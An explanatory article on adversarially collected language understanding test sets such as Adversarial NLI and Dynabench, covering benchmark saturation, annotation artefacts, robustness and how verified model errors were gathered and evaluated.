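# Adversarially Collected Language Understanding Test Sets as Measures of Robustness

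## Why researchers began writing test questions against a model

To build an adversarially collected test set, researchers pick a current model (the reference model), look for examples it gets wrong and keep them. Between 2019 and 2022, they built several such sets to test how well computers understand English. Human annotators wrote the examples for Adversarial NLI and for the Dynabench platform, while Adversarial GLUE came mostly from automated attacks. The researchers wanted tests that would stay difficult for longer than ordinary ones and would measure robustness, which is roughly how well a model performs when its inputs differ from its training data. Critics replied that one model's failures are an unrepresentative sample of the language and may reveal little about the next model.

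### The task and the models

Much of the dispute concerns natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a system reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their crowdworkers one example of each. The premise is a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from it. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so it is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts the premise, provided both sentences describe the same photo.

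About 2,500 workers wrote hypotheses in this way for the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which holds 570,152 pairs. Bowman and colleagues collected four more labels for a tenth of the pairs. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, but all five agreed for only 58%, so people can disagree even about plain captions. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) introduced the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI), which was built in a similar way but takes its premises from ten genres of written and spoken English.

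The models of the time learned such tasks in two stages. Google's language model BERT first trained on books and Wikipedia, mainly by predicting hidden words. It was then fine-tuned, or trained further on labelled examples of a single task. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) feed the premise and hypothesis into the network as one sequence behind an opening marker. The network turns that marker into a list of numbers, C, and a new output layer with weights W converts C into a probability for each label, softmax(CWᵀ). In the larger BERT, which has 340 million parameters, C has 1,024 entries, so the new layer adds only about 3,000 weights for three labels, but fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters. After three passes over 392,000 MNLI training pairs, BERT reached 86.7% accuracy, compared with about a third for random guessing.

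RoBERTa is BERT trained longer on more text, with some changes to the training objective. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned it on SNLI and MNLI together, and it scored 92.6% on SNLI and 90.8% on MNLI. The model had seen hundreds of thousands of pairs from workers who followed the same instructions as the people who wrote the test, so it had ample opportunity to learn any habits those workers had.

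### Saturated tests and annotation artefacts

Two problems led researchers to look for another kind of test. The more visible one was saturation, which occurs when the best scores are so close to the ceiling that a test no longer separates models. GLUE, a suite of nine language understanding tasks that includes MNLI, appeared in 2018. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports that the average score rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 on 24 May 2019, compared with 87.1 for people. By early July the best system had reached 88.4, according to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). The human figure was a deliberately conservative estimate from non-experts who had brief instructions and 20 examples per task. Exceeding it was weak evidence of human-level understanding, but scores this high left GLUE little room to measure further progress.

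Wang and colleagues kept GLUE's two hardest tasks, added harder ones from an open call and released SuperGLUE in May 2019. About twenty months later, in January 2021, a single model of DeBERTa, Microsoft's successor to BERT and RoBERTa, scored 89.9 and an ensemble scored 90.3, compared with 89.8 for humans, as He, Liu and colleagues (2020) report in *DeBERTa*. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cautions that these are average scores and do not put the model ahead of people on every task. Still, Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, judged all eight SuperGLUE tasks effectively saturated. They also recall that the organisers had to exclude most of the proposed tasks because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of crowdworkers on them.

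There were reasons to doubt that saturation reflected real mastery. GLUE came with a separate diagnostic set of expert-written NLI pairs. Wang and colleagues report that systems' answers on this set had a correlation of 0.42 with the correct ones, compared with 0.80 for people, when systems had already passed the human average on GLUE overall.

Annotation artefacts were part of the explanation. These are patterns, left by the way people wrote the examples, that let a model guess the label without doing the task. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained an off-the-shelf text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. The label in NLI depends on how the two texts relate, so this classifier should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, but it did far better.

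They then split each test into an easy part, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. The table gives their accuracy figures in per cent. DIIN was the strongest of the three full NLI models they retested.

| | SNLI | MNLI, genres seen in training | MNLI, new genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| Hypothesis-only classifier | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
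| DIIN, whole test | 86.5 | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| DIIN, easy part | 93.4 | 87.6 | 86.8 |
| DIIN, hard part | 72.7 | 64.1 | 64.4 |

To write a contradiction quickly, workers used "nobody" or "no", or said that the people in the photo were sleeping. To write an entailment, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or removed a number. Neutral hypotheses were longer because workers added a reason or a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions caused some of this, because the dogs example contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause, all of which became cues to the label. The problem extended beyond two corpora. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that Poliak and colleagues (2018) found that hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten NLI data sets.

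The table does not prove that the full models relied only on cues. DIIN stays well above chance on the hard part, and some of those pairs may simply be harder. DIIN also predates BERT. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) later tried a cruder test on the smaller version of BERT. They fine-tuned it on ordinary MNLI pairs and then deleted every noun from the test set, which leaves many pairs close to unintelligible. Accuracy fell from 83.7% to 69.8%, about double the guessing rate. When they deleted the nouns from the training data and left the test set intact, accuracy fell only to 80.7%. They read this as a sign of leftover cues, though they allow that BERT's pretraining on filling in missing words may have helped it in the second experiment.

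### Three things called robustness

Both troubles fed a demand for tests of robustness, a word that covers abilities that need not go together.

Robustness sometimes means accuracy on data from a new source. MNLI can be used to test this, since only five of its ten genres appear in the training data. BERT scored 86.7% on the familiar genres and 85.9% on the unfamiliar ones. This is an easy test, because workers with similar instructions wrote the hypotheses for every genre. Talman and colleagues cite earlier work in which systems did worse when trained on one NLI data set and tested on another.

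Robustness can also mean accuracy under small edits to the text. The right answer then depends on how the edit affects the meaning. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) contrast the oversensitivity of image classifiers, which change their output when someone adds invisible noise, with the overstability of reading systems, which often keep their output when a changed word alters the meaning. Talman and colleagues list failures of both kinds in NLI models. The models made errors when researchers replaced a word with its antonym, and they tended to change their label when researchers swapped the two sentences of a contradiction, which remains a contradiction in either order.

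The most demanding sense of robustness is resistance to an adversary that adapts to the model. Jia and Liang define ordinary accuracy as the average of v(x, f), where f is the model, x runs over a fixed list of examples and v scores the answer. They define adversarial accuracy as the average of v(A(x, f), f), where the adversary A may study f before altering x. If someone publishes the altered examples as a fixed test, the score of a newer model g is the average of v(A(x, f), g). Because the adversary adapted to f, a high score does not show how g would perform against an adversary that adapted to g.

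Researchers in machine learning safety had broader reasons to care about robustness. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) list it as one of four problems, alongside monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. They distinguish rare events from adversaries. A self-driving car has to cope with a stop sign that is tilted, half hidden or printed on a shirt, whereas a malware detector faces someone who rewrites the malware until it goes undetected. They wrote that defences against such attackers were "struggling to keep pace", and urged researchers to look beyond imperceptible changes to the input, since an attack can work without being subtle. They also suggested exploring whether training for the worst an adversary can do might help with rare events. None of their examples involves pairs of sentences, so an NLI score is relevant to them only if the skill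 carries over to those tasks.

### The forerunners

Jia and Liang ran one of the early experiments on SQuAD, a set of reading questions whose answers are phrases in Wikipedia paragraphs. They added a distracting sentence to the end of each paragraph without changing the question or its correct answer. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. A system correctly answered John Elway, but switched to Jeff Dean when they added a sentence saying that Jeff Dean wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A program wrote these sentences by changing names and key words in the question and adding a fake answer. Crowdworkers fixed the grammar, and the attack used whichever version lowered the model's score most. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

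They also tried adding a single approved sentence, picked at random without consulting the model. The four models they studied most closely averaged 75.7 before the attack, about 43 with the random sentence and 31.3 with a sentence chosen by consulting the model. Most of the drop therefore occurred without tailoring the sentence to the model. The random sentence lowered people's scores only from 92.6 to 89.2, so the models' much larger drop was a real failure.

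*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes the Build It Break It shared task, in which teams of builders submitted systems and teams of breakers tried to make them fail. Breakers looked at some of the systems' output, then took a sentence and changed it in one respect. For example, "I love this movie!" might become "I'm mad for this movie!", which is just as favourable but contains a word that a simple system could mistake for a sign of anger. A pair broke a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong. Because the two sentences differ in a known way, a break points to the cause of an error, which a list of errors alone does not. However, few teams took part, and no outside team submitted a system for one of the two tasks.

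In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) had 115 Quizbowl enthusiasts write questions meant to fool a model. Quizbowl is a trivia contest in which the clues to each answer run from obscure to easy. As a writer typed, the screen showed the model's guesses and highlighted the words that led to them. One writer, whose answer was Brahms, saw that an archivist's name gave it away and replaced the name with a description of his job. The model then guessed Chopin. The writers produced 1,213 questions, and Wallace and colleagues had players answer sixty of them mixed with sixty from a school championship. Players got 89.7% of the new questions and 84.2% of the ordinary ones right, a difference that could be due to chance, and buzzed in earlier on the new ones.

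Results were mixed on transfer, the extent to which an example that fools one model also fools others. Questions written against a text-search system also lowered the scores of two neural networks. One of these, which no writer had targeted, dropped from 54.1% to 32.4% in the first round. But questions written against the other neural network had little effect on the search system.

Dinan and colleagues (2019) extended this work from testing models to repairing them. According to Nie and colleagues, Dinan's team used a builder-and-breaker approach to make dialogue safety classifiers more robust.

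### How to find a model's mistakes

In adversarial collection, people look for a model's errors by writing new examples while the model responds. They can use wordplay, background knowledge or indirect descriptions, and they can react to the model's last guess. But they are slow and have to be paid, and someone else has to check that their intended labels are right.

In an automated attack, a program alters existing text and queries the model until the output is wrong. The program can try thousands of variants, but changing even one word can reverse the correct answer. When Wallace and colleagues ran an automatic paraphrasing system on Quizbowl questions, only 3% of its paraphrases were valid. Some attacks combine programs and people. Jia and Liang, for example, used crowdworkers to fix grammar.

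Adversarial filtering removes examples that are easy for a reference model from an existing collection. Bowman and Dahl also apply the term to human-written sets such as Dynabench, because a model's errors determine what enters those tests too. The narrower usage is worth keeping because a filter can only select from what the original writers supplied, which reflects their habits. Gururangan and colleagues considered filtering SNLI and MNLI, but noted that deleting the contradictions that contain "no" would leave the word mostly in entailments and neutral pairs, making it a cue for those labels instead.

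## Adversarial NLI and the claim that human opponents make a longer-lasting test

Nie and colleagues, from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Facebook AI Research, built Adversarial NLI to use human writers' ability to go beyond the examples in an existing collection. They wanted a test that avoided rapid saturation and annotation artefacts.

### The case for human opponents

The team was concerned about saturation because systems were catching up with people on newer tests increasingly quickly. They estimated that systems took around 15 years to approach human performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about 7 years to surpass it on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. In a 2020 conference talk, Nie and colleagues put the figure at two years for SQuAD and one for GLUE. At that pace, a harder test of the same kind would soon be saturated too.

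Annotation artefacts suggested a remedy, which was to have people write examples that the model gets wrong. If a model relies on artefacts or other shortcuts, the shortcut will give the wrong answer in some cases. Someone who can watch the model respond should be able to find these cases by trial and error, even without training in linguistics or knowing what the shortcut is. Nie and colleagues compare these writers to "white hat" hackers, who break into a system so that its owner can repair it.

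Some of the examples that the model gets wrong go into a test set, and others are added to the training data for a stronger model, which the writers then try to fool. This retraining makes the method more than a search for hard questions. As long as the model has a bias that people can exploit, the next round should produce examples that expose it.

The team said they had designed the benchmark to outlast earlier ones and could always collect another round if it saturated quickly. Meta AI (2020) went further in a blog post announcing the data set, writing that the approach "makes this task impossible to saturate". It argued that whenever a model overfits or learns a bias, researchers can add a new round of examples that challenge it.

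That reasoning applies to the procedure, and only while people can still find errors that other people accept as errors. It does not apply to the published R1, R2 and R3 test sets, which are fixed, so models can catch up with them as with any other fixed test set. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports that a reasoning model averaged 77.9% on samples from them in late 2026.

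### One round, step by step

Nie and colleagues recruited writers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They gave each writer a target label and a short passage as the premise. To avoid technical terms, they asked for a statement that was "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither, given the passage.

One example from R2 started with a Wikipedia passage that defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat and contrasts them with ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The target label was contradiction, so the writer had to produce a statement that was definitely incorrect but the model would label as something else. The writer submitted "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat."

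After each attempt, the writer saw the probability the model gave each of the three labels, which showed how close the attempt had come to fooling it. If the model chose the target label, the writer tried another hypothesis for the same passage, up to 5 attempts in R1 and 10 in later rounds. In this case the model chose entailment, so the writer had fooled it.

According to the project's code repository, Nie and colleagues then required the writer to explain why the statement belonged to its category and why the writer thought it was difficult for the system. This writer answered only the first question, saying that melee weapons are good for hand-to-hand combat "but NOT ranged".

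Next, two other people judged the pair. One chose contradiction and the other chose neutral, which is understandable because the passage contrasts the two kinds of weapon without saying that no weapon can be both. A third person broke the tie by choosing contradiction, so the example kept its label. Writers earned a bonus only for examples that fooled the model and passed this check. Without the check, the easiest way to earn the bonus would have been to write ambiguous or mislabelled examples.

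What happened to an example depended on the model's answer and the verifiers' votes:

- If the model was right, the example went into the training set without verification.
- If the model was wrong and the verifiers confirmed the writer's label, the example could go into the training, development or test set.
- If the model was wrong but two verifiers agreed on a different label, the example went into the training set only.
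- If the verifiers could not settle on a label, the team discarded the example.

The development set, which researchers use to tune a model, and the test set therefore contain only verified errors. The team balanced the test set across the three labels, so random guessing scores about 33%. They also reserved some writers for the test set and kept those writers' examples out of training, to check whether a model had learned the task or just the style of particular people. They then trained a new reference model on the enlarged data and started the next round.

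### What changed over three rounds

In R1 the writers faced the larger BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI. In R2 they faced RoBERTa, which was also trained on the R1 data and on FEVER, a fact-checking data set converted to NLI. The team trained several copies with different random seeds and picked one at random for each turn, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. R3 used another RoBERTa ensemble, with the R2 data added to its training data.

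The passages in R1 and R2 came from Wikipedia. R3 added news, fiction, transcripts of court proceedings and presidential debates, WikiHow instructions, and passages from an older NLI data set called RTE. R3 therefore partly tested performance on new genres.

| | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 2,080 | 2,694 | 6,002 |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
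| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Error rate before verification | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Verified error rate | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Mean tries (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) |
| Median seconds per verified example | 125 | 189 | 157 |

Nie and colleagues treat the error rate as a measure of the model, with a lower rate meaning a better model if the writers' skill and the passages' difficulty stay the same. The slight rise in R3 fits this reading, because the new genres made the passages more varied. On R3's Wikipedia passages alone, the verified error rate was 6.9%, and writers needed 7.4 tries on average. In their talk, Nie and colleagues describe the error rate as "halved with 3 rounds", referring to the fall from 29.7% to 14.8% on Wikipedia passages before verification.

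It is less clear that adversarial training caused the fall in error rate. Between R1 and R2, the team switched from BERT to RoBERTa, added FEVER and the R1 data to the training set, and doubled the number of attempts allowed. RoBERTa had a large advantage even without adversarial training. Fine-tuned on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, it got 54.0% of the R1 test right, although that test consists entirely of examples that BERT got wrong. The step from R2 to R3 is a cleaner comparison, since both rounds used RoBERTa ensembles and the main addition was the R2 training data. The verified error rate on Wikipedia passages then fell only from 8.1% to 6.9%. The higher limit on attempts may also explain part of the rise in mean tries, though the median, which is less sensitive to the limit, doubled too.

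Verification removed many of the apparent model errors. Verifiers confirmed the writer's label for about 62% of them in R1, but for only about half in R2 and R3. As the models improved, verifiers rejected the writer's label for a growing share of these apparent errors.

The rates also imply that verified errors are a small part of the training data. The three rounds produced roughly 16,000 of them, and 6,400 went into the development and test sets, which leaves about 10,000 among the 162,865 training examples. Most of the rest are examples that the model got right and nobody checked.

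### What training on the examples achieved

Nie and colleagues conclude that training on more rounds makes a model more robust. The table shows percentage accuracy after they added each round's training data. An asterisk marks a reference model's score on the round that writers collected against it. The MNLI column covers the genres seen in training.

| Model and training data | R1 | R2 | R3 | MNLI |
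|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI, MNLI | 0.0* | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| BERT: with R1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 86.3 |
| BERT: with R1 and R2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 86.3 |
| BERT: with all three rounds | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 85.6 |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MNLI, FEVER | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa: with R1 | 68.7 | 19.3* | 22.0 | 90.9 |
| RoBERTa: with R1 and R2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4* | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa: with all three rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |

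The gains are large, but most of them appear only once a model has trained on examples from the same round as the test. BERT shows this most clearly, because nobody wrote R2 or R3 to fool it. Training on R1 raised its R2 score from 28.9% to 32.6% and barely changed its R3 score. Adding R2 raised the R3 score to 33.4%, about what guessing would achieve. BERT scored well above that only after training on R3 data. The R2 data also raised BERT's R1 score by 13 points, but gains on earlier rounds matter less for a model in use, which has to cope with new attacks.

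The team also checked whether the gains came only from having more data. They trained one RoBERTa model on a sample of SNLI and MNLI, and another on a set of the same size in which adversarial examples replaced part of the sample. The replacement raised development-set accuracy from 45.1% to 72.6% on R1, from 26.1% to 42.9% on R2 and from 27.1% to 42.0% on R3, so the kind of data mattered, not just the amount. On SNLI and MNLI, the scores moved by half a point or less, some up and some down. Nie and colleagues describe this as an improvement that extends to SNLI and MNLI, but the figures better support the weaker claim that the adversarial examples did no harm there.

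Adversarial NLI also reports record scores on older tests, but on SNLI nearly all of the improvement came from RoBERTa itself. RoBERTa scored 92.7% without any adversarial data and 92.9% after training on R1 and R2, compared with a previous best of 91.6%.

In a further experiment, a model learned much more from verified errors than from the same number of unverified examples. In the later rounds, a model trained only on unverified examples did no better than guessing. This supports the central idea that a confirmed failure is unusually informative. It also means that the writers produced less useful material than the size of the training set suggests.

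### New writers and stress tests

After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 53.7% on the whole test and 49.7% on the examples from writers who contributed only to the test set. Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible and conclude that their models do not rely too heavily on writers' styles.

The earlier rows of their results suggest a less favorable reading, because the gap between the test-only writers and the whole test opened during training. Before RoBERTa had seen any adversarial data, it scored 33.7% on the test-only writers' examples and 32.8% overall, so those examples were no harder to begin with. Training then raised its score by 20.9 points on the whole test but by 16.0 on the test-only writers. About three quarters of the improvement carried over to writers it had not trained on, which is a good result, but a gap of four points is not trivial when the whole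 gain is about twenty.

The team also used two outside tests, one of which was SNLI-Hard, a subset of difficult SNLI examples identified by Gururangan and colleagues. RoBERTa scored 84.5% on it when trained without adversarial data and 84.7% when all three rounds were added, so the adversarial examples made almost no difference.

Naik and colleagues built the NLI stress tests in 2018, using simple rules to produce sentences with particular difficulties, such as antonyms or spelling errors. Nie and colleagues tuned each model on a stress test's development examples before scoring it on that test. Adding the adversarial data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, and on antonyms from 81.6% to 85.9%. It made no real difference to accuracy on the tests of sentence length and spelling errors.

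Nie and colleagues report that the adversarial data also helped with negation and with word overlap, where the two texts share many words regardless of their relation. But in their results, accuracy on negation rose only from 61.9% to 62.2%, and accuracy on word overlap fell from 67.9% to 67.4%. In the later talk, they dropped word overlap from the list of improvements but kept negation. Accuracy improved a lot on numbers and moderately on antonyms. The gain on numbers makes sense, because about two fifths of the R1 and R2 development examples involve numerical reasoning. The overall pattern looks more like practice at particular skills than a general increase in robustness.

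### A model that never sees the premise

The team repeated the hypothesis-only check to see whether artefacts remained, this time comparing RoBERTa trained on hypotheses alone with RoBERTa trained on full pairs. The MNLI column again covers the familiar genres, and all figures are percentages.

| RoBERTa trained on | R1 | R2 | R3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, full pairs | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
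| All data, hypotheses only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| SNLI and MNLI, hypotheses only | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 71.8 | 62.0 |

On R3, the full model scored 44.4% and the version that wasn't given the passage scored 42.8%. Including the passage therefore raised the score by 1.6 points, compared with 24 points on R1.

Nie and colleagues considered two explanations, that the test was very difficult or that the training data were poor. To rule out poor data, they trained RoBERTa on Adversarial NLI alone. It reached 86.3% on MNLI, roughly what BERT achieved after training on SNLI and MNLI combined, almost six times as much data. They inferred that the training data were good and that the test sets must be so hard that the best models could not beat a guess based on the hypothesis alone.

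The experiment shows that a model can learn ordinary NLI from the adversarial pairs. The comparison is generous, though, because it compares RoBERTa with the weaker BERT. RoBERTa scored 90.8% when trained on SNLI and MNLI. More importantly, a good MNLI score does not show that a model can learn the skills needed for R3 from these pairs.

A third possibility is that the way the test was built brought the two scores close together, even though the models were doing quite different things. The R3 test consists of errors made by RoBERTa models that were given both texts. A new RoBERTa, even with more training, is likely to repeat some of those errors, which would lower its score. The hypothesis-only model processes the examples differently, so it is less likely to fail on the same ones.

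*PECO* (Saxon, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found evidence of this. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on one data set at a time, got 49.8% on R3 with full pairs and 48.1% with hypotheses only. Both models were right on only about 27% of the test examples, close to the 24% expected if their successes were unrelated. They should have got largely the same examples right if the full model had been falling back on cues in the hypothesis. The hypothesis-only model alone was right on about another 21%. The full model apparently used the passage and was often misled by it.

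Other models also did better than the team's conclusion implies. XLNet, a rival of BERT, scored 48.3% on R3 in the original results. On the project's leaderboard in January 2021, Nie and colleagues listed ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, at 53.4% after training on the same mix of data, more than ten points above the hypothesis-only RoBERTa's 42.8%. A hypothesis-only ALBERT might also beat 42.8%, so the passage's true benefit could be smaller than that gap. Still, the near tie on R3 seems largely specific to RoBERTa, and it does not prove that the passages were useless to every model of the time.

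Adversarial collection reduced the artefacts in Adversarial NLI but did not remove them. Hypothesis-only models that had learned their cues from SNLI and MNLI scored no better than chance on all three rounds. This is what one would expect if the reference models had learned those cues, because a hypothesis that followed them would have failed to fool the model. But hypothesis-only models trained on the new data scored well above chance, so the writers had left new cues. Nie and colleagues attribute these to the ways people phrase things, such as using more negation in contradictions. By the measure of Saxon and colleagues, a hypothesis-only model beats always choosing the most common label by 14.6 points on R3, 24.2 on MNLI and 37.8 on SNLI.

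Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reached a similar conclusion by repeating Talman and colleagues' noun-deletion test. They calculated how much of a model's performance above chance survived:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy on intact text − chance)

Systems that answer directly kept between 36% and 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, and between 14% and 29% on Adversarial NLI. A released RoBERTa model trained on all three rounds kept 24%, with its average accuracy falling from 56.1% to about 39%. The one system that reasoned before answering showed a smaller gap between the tasks, keeping 38% on Adversarial NLI and 43% on MNLI, though the researchers tested it on only 400 examples per task.

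The drop could also be this large because the passages in Adversarial NLI are longer than MNLI's and full of names and dates, so deleting the nouns may remove more of the information a reader needs. To isolate the effect of cues, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had two language models write new hypotheses for recent Wikipedia sentences, some in MNLI's style and some under instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. Volunteers checked the labels. All eight large language models in the experiment kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items. Cues therefore explain at least part of the resilience on MNLI, and a plausible reason models do worse on Adversarial NLI without nouns is that it has fewer cues.

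### Which inferences fooled the models

The examples that writers used to fool the models also show what the models found difficult. Nie and colleagues had an expert label 500 development examples from each round with the one or more kinds of inference each required. Reasoning from outside facts was the most common kind in every round, rising from 53% of examples in R1 to 63% in R3. Numerical reasoning fell from 38% in R1 to 32% in R2 and 10% in R3.

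In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela later extended the exercise to all 3,200 development examples. A linguist labelled an example with an inference type only if a person would need that type of inference to reach the right answer. The table shows the percentage of examples that needed each type.

| Type of inference | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
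| Reasoning: outside facts, plausibility, parts and wholes | 58.4 | 62.7 | 63.9 |
| Numerical: dates, ages, counting | 40.8 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
| Basic: negation, comparison, word meaning, idioms | 31.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| Tricky: word order, implied meaning, wordplay | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 |
| Reference: pronouns, names, family relations | 24.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 |

The examples needed very different kinds of knowledge. In R3, a news report describes a motorcyclist who hit a lamppost, and the hypothesis is "The Lamppost was stationary." People accept this as entailment because lampposts do not normally move, but the model labeled it neutral. An R1 passage mentions a journalist's assassination, and in the hypothesis another person "laid waste" to him. The writer suspected that the model had not learned the phrase.

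An R2 writer combined arithmetic with wordplay. The passage describes the 2004 film *Toolbox Murders* as a remake of a 1978 film with the same name, and the hypothesis calls *Toolbox Murders* "both 41 years old and 15 years old". That was true in 2019, when the writer wrote it, but has been false since, so saturation is not the only way a fixed test can go out of date.

The share of numerical examples fell slightly between R1 and R2 and by more in R3. Williams and colleagues suggest that the first fall may have happened because models trained on earlier rounds got better at numbers, so writers had to find other ways to fool them. That would be evidence that the procedure worked. The change of genres better explains the larger fall in R3. Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, and 39.7% of the Wikipedia examples needed numerical reasoning, compared with 17.2% for news, 10.5% for instructions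 and 3.5% for fiction. Together with the totals for each round, these figures imply that about 40% of R3's Wikipedia examples were still numerical, the same share as in R1.

The models may still have learned something about numbers. On Wikipedia passages, verified errors of all kinds became less frequent per attempt between R1 and R3, so numerical errors did too, though no faster than the others.

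Williams and colleagues also examined which types remained difficult for models fine-tuned on all three rounds. ALBERT, the best of the eight they tested, gave the correct label an average probability of 0.64 on numerical examples and 0.56 on tricky ones. Among the common subtypes, models still had difficulty with outside facts, with identifying expressions that refer to the same thing, with negation and with changes in word order. These subtypes are common in the development sets and so probably in the training data, which makes a lack of examples an unlikely explanation. Assigning the categories takes some judgement. When a second expert relabelled 300 examples, the two experts agreed on 72% of decisions about the broad types, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

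## Dynabench and the claim that only a renewed test can last

The published test sets of Adversarial NLI are fixed, so keeping it difficult meant collecting new rounds. In September 2020 Facebook AI (later Meta AI) opened Dynabench, a website where people could keep writing examples meant to fool newer models. It began with NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection.

### The argument for a moving target

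In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) argue that every fixed test set becomes outdated. They point to the rapid saturation of GLUE, which its designers had thought too hard for existing methods, and to models with superhuman scores that still failed on simple examples. Kiela and colleagues therefore wanted to track how often people could fool the best current model. They were more interested in the worst case than the average one, because a system in a critical setting has to cope with whatever people say to it.

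Meta AI's launch announcement, *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), compares a fixed test to an exam that a student can pass by memorising facts, and Dynabench to an oral exam with unexpected questions. The comparison is fair, because the writers adapt to the model under test in each new round. As with Adversarial NLI, Meta AI also claims that the process cannot saturate. But it would saturate if writers could hardly ever find a valid error, because the error rate would then be close to zero for every good model.

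### The platform and its first four tasks

Writers on Dynabench follow much the same steps as those for Adversarial NLI, but they also work with other kinds of text. Meta AI gives the example of a glowing restaurant review that says the tacos "are to die for" and that it "stinks" that the writer can't return soon. A model might mistake this for a complaint. The model runs on a server and responds almost at once, and the writer can ask to see how much each word contributed to the prediction. Researchers could recruit volunteers through the website or connect it to paid workers on Mechanical Turk.

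For NLI, Dynabench took over the three rounds of Adversarial NLI and started a fourth. The premises came from a more varied set of Wikipedia articles, and the writers tried to fool two models with different architectures, so that the examples would be less specific to one model. When Kiela and colleagues published their figures, the fourth round had added only about 1,000 examples to the 169,265 from the first three.

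The question answering data came from *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020). Writers read a Wikipedia passage, asked a question about it and highlighted the answer. The model won if its answer overlapped enough with the writer's (an F1 score above 40%), so "New York City" would pass for "New York". The team ran this separately against BiDAF, an older type of network, and against BERT and RoBERTa, and kept 12,000 questions from each. Before the questions were validated, writers beat BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%. In Dynabench, all three collections make up the first round. In the second, writers faced a RoBERTa model trained on those questions and on SQuAD.

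*DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) collected sentiment data in two rounds, only the second of which took place on Dynabench. In the first, the team searched Yelp reviews for sentences likely to confuse a RoBERTa model. Half of these came from reviews whose rating conflicted with the model's prediction, such as a sentence in a one-star review that the model called positive. Because a bad review can contain a positive sentence, five crowdworkers labelled each one. In 47% of cases, the majority label was positive, negative or neutral and contradicted the model. The team then trained a new model with the first-round data, and crowdworkers wrote sentences to fool it, mostly by editing sentences from real reviews. They succeeded about 19% of the time. The fall from 47% to 19% doesn't measure the model's improvement, because the first figure comes from sentences the team searched for and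 the second from live attempts to fool the model.

Potts and colleagues built the test sets so that the current model scored no better than chance, and kept only sentences on which at least four of the five workers agreed. They also set a rule for renewal. Once a model matched the workers' F1 scores, which they estimated at 88 for the first round and 90 for the second, they would consider those rounds solved and use that model to collect the next one.

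In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran four rounds of data collection on hate speech, with about 10,000 entries in each. They hired and trained twenty annotators because the subject is complex and distressing. The first reference model was a RoBERTa trained on 468,928 entries from eleven public data sets, and the team retrained it after every round. From the second round on, half the entries were small edits meant to reverse the label of an existing entry, for example by changing the target of an insult from an ethnic group to the local council. The model got 54.7% of entries wrong in the first round, then 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three.

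### What the verified error rate measures

Kiela and colleagues compare models by their verified error rate, V / N, where N is the number of examples that writers submitted and V is the number of those examples that the model got wrong and whose labels other people confirmed.

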